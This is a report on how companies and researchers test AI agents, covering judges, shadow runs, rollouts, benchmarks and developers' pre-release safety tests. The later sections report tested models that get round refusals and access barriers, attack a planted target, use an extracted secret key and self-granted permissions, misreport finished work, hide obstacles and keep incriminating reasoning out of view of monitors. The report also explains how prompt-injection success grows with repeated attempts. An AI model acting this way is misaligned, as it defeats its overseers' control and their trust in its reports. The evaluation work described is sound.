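The shop can use these two rates to correct the judge's results on new conversations. If the judge flags a share f of the new conversations, catches a share c of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share b of the good ones, the estimated share of faulty conversations is (f − b) / (c − b). If it flags 8% of a new batch, the estimate is (8 − 5) / (70 − 5), or about 4.6%. However, the catch rate was measured on only 20 faulty conversations, so the true rate could be from roughly 48% to 85%. The shop should collect more faulty conversations before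 it relies on this estimate.

All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. In the setup Pan and colleagues describe, the judge also gives a confidence score, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed to find cases where the judge is confident but wrong. Huxiu recommends using ordinary software for clear-cut checks, such as whether the agent made a forbidden tool call, since software is cheaper and more consistent. People can then focus on new rules, disputed high-risk cases and keeping the judge accurate.

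#### A trial run alongside staff

Past cases can be out of date, so the shop next tries the agent on live requests in what engineers often call a shadow run. For two weeks, every request goes to both an employee and the agent. The scaffold lets the agent read the live order but records its proposed refund instead of issuing it, and only the employee replies to the customer.

Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 240 of 4,000 requests. A supervisor decides that the agent was wrong in 150 of these, the staff were wrong in 60, and the policy was unclear in the other 30. The visible error rate is then about 3.8% for the agent and 1.5% for the staff. Most of the surveyed teams lacked this kind of comparison with existing work. These rates leave out requests on which both made the same mistake.

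A shadow run is also a poor test of conversation, because the customer answers the employee's question, not the one the agent would have asked. Once the two take different approaches, the comparison is no longer valid. Shadow runs work best for decisions that depend on a single message and a record.

Some companies keep agents in a similar position permanently. One agent described in the interviews diagnoses failures in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, who decide what to do. Several teams also released their agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone nearby can correct them. Employees were the main users of 52% of the deployed agents in the survey.

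#### Gradual rollout and rollback

Finally the shop lets the agent handle a random 5% of requests, then 25%, then all of them. Before starting, the shop writes down what would make it stop the rollout, such as two payments to the wrong card in one week. Because it assigns requests at random, it can compare complaints and repeat contacts from customers the agent served with those from customers employees served. Pan and colleagues found that the teams without test sets relied on such comparisons, called A/B tests, or on user feedback and monitoring.

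A small first stage limits the harm from a fault but also makes the fault less likely to show up. At 5% of the shop's 2,000 weekly requests, the agent handles 100 a week. A fault that affects one request in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing in that week, compared with 92% in a week at the 25% stage. The shop should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of requests handled as well as elapsed time.

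Companies also roll out changes one department at a time. Tetrate sells software that chooses a model for each request, and its customers start by using it with one team. According to Marshall, they make automatic selection the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

Rollback means returning to the previous arrangement. After the first release, that means giving the work back to staff, so the shop can't reassign all of them on the day the agent goes live. After later releases, it means restoring the last good version of the agent. The shop has to keep that version's model, instructions, tools and permissions together, because instructions written for one model may not suit another. Rollback stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid to the wrong card. To recover it, the shop needs traces that show which customers the faulty version served.

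*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports a survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing agent after deployment. On its own, this does not show that 74% failed with agents. The figure could include companies whose safety procedures worked, such as one that withdrew a faulty version for an afternoon, as well as companies that abandoned their agents for good.

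### Testing again when the model changes

An agent that passed all these tests can get worse when its developer or deployer replaces the model. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product. At 70% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria for judging the results. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the lack of criteria may partly explain the low confidence, since a team that has never defined a good result would struggle to tell whether a new model produces better ones.

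The doubts appear justified. In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% of the respondents' companies had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the software around it. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change nearly effortless. In 45% of cases, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

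Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed ran old models alongside new ones for this reason. The shop can likewise keep its refund agent on the old model while it tests the new one on the 100 past cases and in a shadow run, and switch only if the new one does better on refunds.

Lu and colleagues built another benchmark, *AlphaEval*, from the work of seven companies that use agents in their core business. They worked with each company to find out what it needed, turned those needs into tasks with automatic scoring, and revised the tasks over several rounds. They kept the difficulties that benchmark designers usually remove, such as vague instructions and facts scattered across PDFs and spreadsheets. The 94 tasks cover six occupational fields. Depending on the task, the scoring compares the output with a reference answer, applies a marking scheme, runs code or uses a model as judge.

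Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four coding products. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest, at 64.41 out of 100. Scores by field ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

The effect of the scaffold may last longer. Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in Codex, 11 points less than in Claude Code. Part of the gap could come from running Anthropic's model in a product that OpenAI designed around its own models. But Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that the scaffold now matters more than which leading model is used. Box tests models and scaffolds together, and the shop should too, because a model that does well in one product may not do well in another.

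The benchmark's method is more useful to a company deploying an agent than its ranking is. The shop can't learn from the benchmark whether its own refunds will go to the right card, but like any company, it can turn its own requirements into tests in the same way.

### Releasing changes on automated checks alone

In 2026 VentureBeat repeatedly asked companies whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production on automated test results alone, with no human review. The share that already allowed this or was building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

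Both figures cover only organisations that deploy autonomous agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the June result as 66% of all respondents. The August figure is 47% when calculated the same way. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to the consultancy Renascence.

| Measure | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow it or are building towards it, all respondents | 66% | – | 47% |
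| Allow it or are building towards it, agent deployers only | – | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human review, agent deployers only | – | 20% | 42% |

Most companies in these figures had not removed human review. In August, 32% of companies deploying agents allowed changes without human review, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were still working towards allowing this.

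Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 19 percentage points. About 118 of August's respondents deployed agents. If the proportion was similar in July, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points in random samples.

However, the samples were not random, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members who chose to take part. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but this change can't explain the fall. They were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Support within this group fell from 88% to 61%.

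Use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the groups differed in ways other than job role. Companies rarely change their software that fast, so the August survey probably reached a different set of companies. That could also explain some of the fall in support for unreviewed changes.

Between June and August, the share of all respondents that already allowed unreviewed changes went from 34% to 27%, which is within the margin of error. The share building towards it fell from 33% to 20%, a drop larger than the margin of error. If companies did change, they changed their plans more than their practice. August's respondents were very probably more cautious than July's, but it is much less certain that any particular company changed its mind. VentureBeat could find out by surveying the same companies twice.

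In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. In June the share was 50% of all respondents, or about 54% excluding organisations that run no such tests. These figures are the share of respondents reporting at least one such failure, not the rate at which agents fail, and a company with 50 agents has more chances of a failure than a company with two.

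Only 5% of respondents to the June survey fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results matched real outcomes poorly. In Renascence's account of the July survey, that share fell to 19%, while the share reporting a failure after a passed test barely changed, at 49%. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most, and 21% chose automated testing. Companies that plan to let some changes through without review are therefore not necessarily planning to employ fewer reviewers.

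## What controlled task tests predict about real work

A shop that tests its own refund agent learns how one agent performs in one job. To compare many agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers quote the results when they release a model. A high score predicts good work only if the tasks resemble the job and the scoring measures success accurately, and even then the agent may not succeed every time.

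### How an agent benchmark works

An agent benchmark has four parts. The task describes what the agent should achieve. The environment is a working copy of the software the agent needs, and researchers reset it before each run so that earlier runs don't affect the result. A checker, usually a program, decides whether the agent succeeded. The score is normally the share of runs that pass.

SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark in which agents solve real software problems from public GitHub projects without help, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The agent works in a copy of the project's code, and the benchmark then runs tests on the changed program. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026, and at 95.0% on the older SWE-bench Verified. Scores this high leave little room to show further progress.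 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports November scores of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, which are harder coding tests.

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. Its original tasks took a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the orders through an email account and a bank account, react to a new email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

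The simulated shop from the first section is the retail part of τ-bench. It has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change data, according to *CAST* (2026). The model that plays the customer follows a written brief, and some briefs contain traps. In one by Yao and colleagues, a shy customer asks to return a portable charger but, before confirming, decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet as well. The shop has a one-return rule, so an agent that registers the charger too early cannot add the other items.

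| Benchmark | What the checker examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests of the changed program | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 27 checkpoints per task, all of which must pass | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | The share of checkpoints that pass | 89.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | The final state of the company's records | 87.9% (Qwen3.5, as listed in October 2026) |

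OSWorld's strict and partial scores are not comparable. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. If all checkpoints counted equally, an agent that missed one of 27 checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, more than twice its strict score. An expense claim with one wrong figure may be nearly as much trouble as no claim, so the strict score is usually the better guide for work that nobody will check.

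The customer-service score for Qwen3.5, an open model that companies can run on their own computers, is an average of 84.4% in retail, 81.5% for an airline and 97.8% for a telecom company, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. The test dates from February 2026. GPT-4o scored 61% in retail in 2024. The improvement since then is large, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and the simulated customer have changed.

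### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score does not show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. That spread has a large effect on pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k tries. The table shows three invented agents that all succeed in 90% of runs.

| How the failures are spread | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 90% chance of success | 90% | 0.9^8 = 43% |
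| Half the tasks always succeed, half have an 80% chance | 90% | (1 + 0.8^8) / 2 = 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% |

Real agents show a mixture of these patterns. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. On the rest, the result varied from run to run.

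A company can plan around predictable failures. If a shop's agent always fails at exchanges that involve two orders, the shop can send those requests to staff. If any request might fail, staff have to check all of them or the shop has to accept some errors.

Repeated runs also help show whether one model is really better than another. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash initially beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. The researchers ran the whole benchmark twice more to see whether the order held. A gap that small is not enough reason for a buyer to choose one model over the other.

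#### Are newer models more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

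Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Most models still performed well when tools failed. Many were more sensitive to the wording of a request than to tool failures, so a customer who asks to "end my plan" could get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription".

The finding of slow progress depends partly on how reliability is defined. Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score of 1, just like an agent that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though it has become more useful.

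This measure also makes up only one-ninth of the overall reliability score. Agents score higher on other parts for taking the same steps and using a similar amount of computing each time. A shop would hardly mind if its agent sometimes looked up the order before the customer's details, as long as the refund was right. The overall score helps judge how predictable an agent is, but pass^k is a better guide to whether the agent is good enough for a job, because it rises with ability as well as consistency.

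#### Humanity's First Exam

Recent models have improved quickly on a measure similar to pass^k, but their scores on it are still lower than their single-try scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model counts as reliable on a family if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers estimated reliability from six tries at each question.

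| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

If every try had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed 16 times in a row 70% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 23% of the time. Their actual results are much better because their errors are concentrated in relatively few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries.

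About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging positions. Longer reasoning did little to correct these mistakes. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This could be a problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, although an agent may also be able to read a web page's underlying text.

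The exam does not measure how often models fail at ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had already answered incorrectly. Each question called for a single response without tools, so the results apply to models rather than complete agents. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people solved. Each person answered a question only once, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 16-try scores.

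### The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work than most benchmarks. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, each with a brief, the input files and the finished human work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, video production and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

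An agent receives a project's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. One submitted video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

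By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous version. Within 13 months, agents went from failing almost every project to completing about two in five, and more than half of that gain came with Fable 5.2. Forecasts of what agents cannot do at work can evidently become outdated quickly.

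The automation rate counts a small project as much as a large one. In 2025 the projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half the percentage of projects it completed. If Fable 5.2 also does better on cheaper projects, the projects it completes are worth less than 41% of the total value.

The quality of the judging matters more now that many projects pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all submissions failed in 2025, and two people who each approved 3% of submissions at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

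An agent that scores below 100% is not necessarily worse than a typical freelancer. The original freelancer's work sets the standard, so a second professional with the same brief would probably fail on some projects too. But the index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. It also leaves out back-end programming, because it is hard to judge on the evaluators' web platform, and agents may well be better at that than at design.

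### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. It estimates this time for each of 228 tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 50%.

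METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for a success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that cannot accept failure in half of its tasks.

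Measured horizons have risen fast. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, had one of nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks probably can't measure the best models of late 2026 well.

The method is weakest on long tasks. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The upper end of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate. METR has also corrected an error in its calculation, which until March 2026 included an unintended adjustment to the fitted curve.

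A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, so it cannot be compared directly with the length of turns in Claude Code. METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent could also run all night on a task that a person would finish in 20 minutes.

The human times also come from skilled people who are new to the project, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the software would often need less than five hours for a task at a five-hour horizon. The horizon applies to METR's kinds of task rather than to work in general.

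### Why scores can be too low

#### Faulty checkers and broken tasks

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. In 16 runs the agent had done the task correctly but the checker had rejected it, and in another seven the task was impossible. In total, 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%) were wrongly recorded as failures.

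One OSWorld task required an agent to report the computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery data. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still failed. In an AssistantBench task, an agent used the live web, where one search engine returned an error and another required proof that the user was human.

If an agent scores 60% and 15.3% of its recorded failures are wrong, its true score is about 66%. This assumes that none of its recorded passes are wrong, which Dong and colleagues could not check because they examined only failures. A larger share of a strong agent's recorded failures may be wrong, because as agents improve, they solve the fair tasks and the broken ones make up more of the tasks they still fail.

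XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking its OSWorld benchmark before releasing it in 2024. It later collected about 300 reported issues and published a repaired version. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 failures from the repaired version and found that 10 were still wrongly marked as failures. For OSWorld 2.0, the lab had two people complete every task, then ran several leading agents to look for correct solutions that the checker would reject.

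Wrong answer keys can raise or lower an agent's score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes keys with the wrong passenger details, tasks set on dates that had already passed, and keys that required cancelling flights against the airline's policy. An agent could pass those last tasks only by breaking the policy. τ-bench's maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original collection as outdated.

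#### Weak scaffolds

A score depends on both the model and its scaffold, as the 11-point difference between two coding products in AlphaEval showed. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through text commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer by sight. The difference is only two projects, so it is weak evidence about these two scaffolds. But a company that has built a better scaffold for its own work can reasonably expect to beat a published score.

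### Why scores can be too high

#### Leaked answers

An agent can score well on a test because it has seen the answers. Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* reports that one of its scaffolds showed the model some examples from the test as demonstrations. The maintainers removed all results from that scaffold in December 2025 and kept those from another scaffold.

A benchmark's answers can also leak during a run, since an agent with web access may find them online. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites where some of the human work appears. Even when tasks are private, some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

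Checkers can also approve bad work. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looked only at the places along the way, a driving route would pass. The researchers searched for such loopholes by hand and with coding agents that tried to exploit the scoring.

#### Tidy instructions

Benchmark tasks are usually clearer than real ones, because a checker needs a definite right answer. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often depends on earlier conversations and on other people. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass code that is too badly organised to use.

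The two versions of OSWorld suggest how large the effect of untidiness could be. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in the repaired original but only 20.6% of the long workflows in version 2.0. It could click and type well enough, but agents in the new test forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. The new tasks are also about 48 times longer, so untidiness explains only part of the drop.

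Agents can also struggle with a company's own rules. In a newer banking part of τ-bench, the agent does not receive the bank's policy at the start. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), leading models scored around 25% on a single try in published results, and only about 40% when the instructions included the documents needed for each task. Missing information was therefore a serious problem but not the main one. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, but a shop whose refund rules are spread across emails and employees' memories should still expect its agent to do worse than the retail score suggests.

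### What tests miss when people help

Most benchmarks score an agent working alone, whereas companies often use agents together with staff. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer-parts shop that includes both kinds of work, but they scored only tasks the agent had to complete alone. In December 2025 the best model tested, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks. All the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the test.

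A colleague could easily have caught some of the failures. When GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns", it missed one from a parent whose child had bought something without permission. The parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, so the item clearly had to be returned. In another task, a customer asked about graphics cards and gave the name that should be on the account. GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name, a misreading that one question to the customer would have cleared up in a live conversation.

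Human help is most useful when checking the work is much quicker than doing it. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a submission, while the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. A client could let an agent try first, losing little time on each failure and saving most of a working day or more on each success. This would save time overall even at a success rate well below 41%. Checking would take the client longer, though, because the evaluators had a finished human version for comparison, and some faults appear only when someone uses the work.

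To check a refund handled by an agent, an employee has to look at the order, the policy and the payment card, which is most of the job. An agent that succeeds 41% of the time would therefore save no work. Even if it succeeded 90% of the time, the shop would have to find the wrong refunds itself or let customers find them.

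## Safety tests before release by developers and outside evaluators

Capability benchmarks measure whether an agent completes a task. Before release, developers also run safety tests to see whether the agent helps a criminal, follows instructions that an attacker has planted, or spends a user's money without asking. They usually publish the results in a system card.

In July 2025, OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, an early example of a card that covered an agent and not only a model. OpenAI tested whether the agent resisted prompt injection and whether it asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases. As a precaution, the company applied its safeguards for "High" biological risk, although it had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

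In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, both with system cards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's card, quotes the card's finding that the new model performed much like its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether it keeps to its limits. The more detailed results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are therefore still a fair guide to the company's agents.

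### What developers test

#### Harmful requests

Developers test for misuse by giving the agent a request it should refuse, such as one for help with fraud, and the tools to carry it out. OpenAI bases these tests on difficult conversations from real use. It scores the agent's actions as well as its final message, because an agent could look up a victim's address before refusing to go further. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates do not represent ordinary use.

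Anthropic runs similar tests on agents that write code or operate a computer, and also checks whether a model will run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often. An agent could pass all these tests by refusing everything, so both companies also check how often their models refuse legitimate requests.

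Newer models can be less resistant than older ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI found this with GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol, and then adjusted what both models refuse. Mowshowitz considers the adjustment a partial remedy.

#### Unauthorised and destructive actions

An agent can also cause harm while working on a legitimate request. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, many items looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent should stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

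| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

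The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but made little difference to Astra, which had probably learned much of the same caution in training. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent asks permission only when it recognises that an action needs it, and it may not notice that an attachment contains private data. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

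OpenAI also tested what agents do when something blocks them. In Codex, a second model can review a risky command and refuse it, with a message telling the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary barrier, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The shop's refund agent, for example, might get round a limit on refund size by issuing two smaller refunds. Ordinary barriers don't come with an instruction like the one in the refusal message. The tests differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that deployers should explicitly forbid workarounds.

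Another test used cybersecurity problems so hard that agents almost never solve them. OpenAI planted an easier target in the surrounding test software, which the agent was not supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. Astra left it alone and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in an unusual setting.

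In the broadest of these tests, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models regenerate it while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper agent, gave it every available permission and switched off approval for individual actions.

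Astra averaged about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a week could expect around 60 a week. Minor flags, for faults such as overstated confidence, appeared in 13.6% of tasks.

The true rates could be higher. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and found separately that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. This matters less for highly destructive acts, which OpenAI finds a monitor can often catch from the actions alone.

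#### False reports of finished work

A supervisor who cannot read everything an agent produces has to rely on its final report. OpenAI's coding test counts final messages that misrepresent the work, for example by reporting checks the agent never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI disabled the search tool for a task that required searching and counted how often the agent failed to disclose this in its answer. Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. In both tests, OpenAI chose tasks likely to expose the problem or left out the instructions its products use to discourage it.

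OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports under "Blocker Deception" that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI, new instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but a shop that builds its own agent on one of these models would have to write and test its own instructions. Otherwise the agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way without mentioning that the payment system was down.

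#### Dangerous capabilities

Developers also measure how much an agent could contribute to a serious attack if its safeguards failed. A model that crosses a set threshold needs stronger protection. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It defines a model with this rating as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating and is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement.

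The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The blog post *It was in the system card*, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that the model completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts.

In Anthropic's biology exercise, people spent up to 16 hours on research scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, however. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the next biology threshold, but asks the company to specify what result would cross it. This request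 is fair, because a vague threshold could let a developer approve a series of small increases without ever having to decide that the risk has changed.

### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

To test for prompt injection, testers give the agent a legitimate task and plant an instruction in something it will read. The attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, that is 63% over 100 attempts. Actual attempts are not independent, as shown by the security firm Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

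| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Independent attempts at 4.7% | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Testers therefore can't calculate the risk over many attempts from the single-attempt rate alone and have to measure it by making repeated attempts.

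The relevant number of attempts depends on where the agent works. Someone who can post product reviews can easily try a hundred versions, and each review may reach thousands of agents. An agent that reads only documents written by a shop's staff faces far fewer attempts, though one careless copy and paste could still bring in hostile text.

A developer can make the same model look safer or less safe by choosing what to count. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts by OpenAI's own automated attacker, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses that attacker to train the model, so the result partly reflects this training. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0%. Both results show a large improvement, but the second is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

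### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

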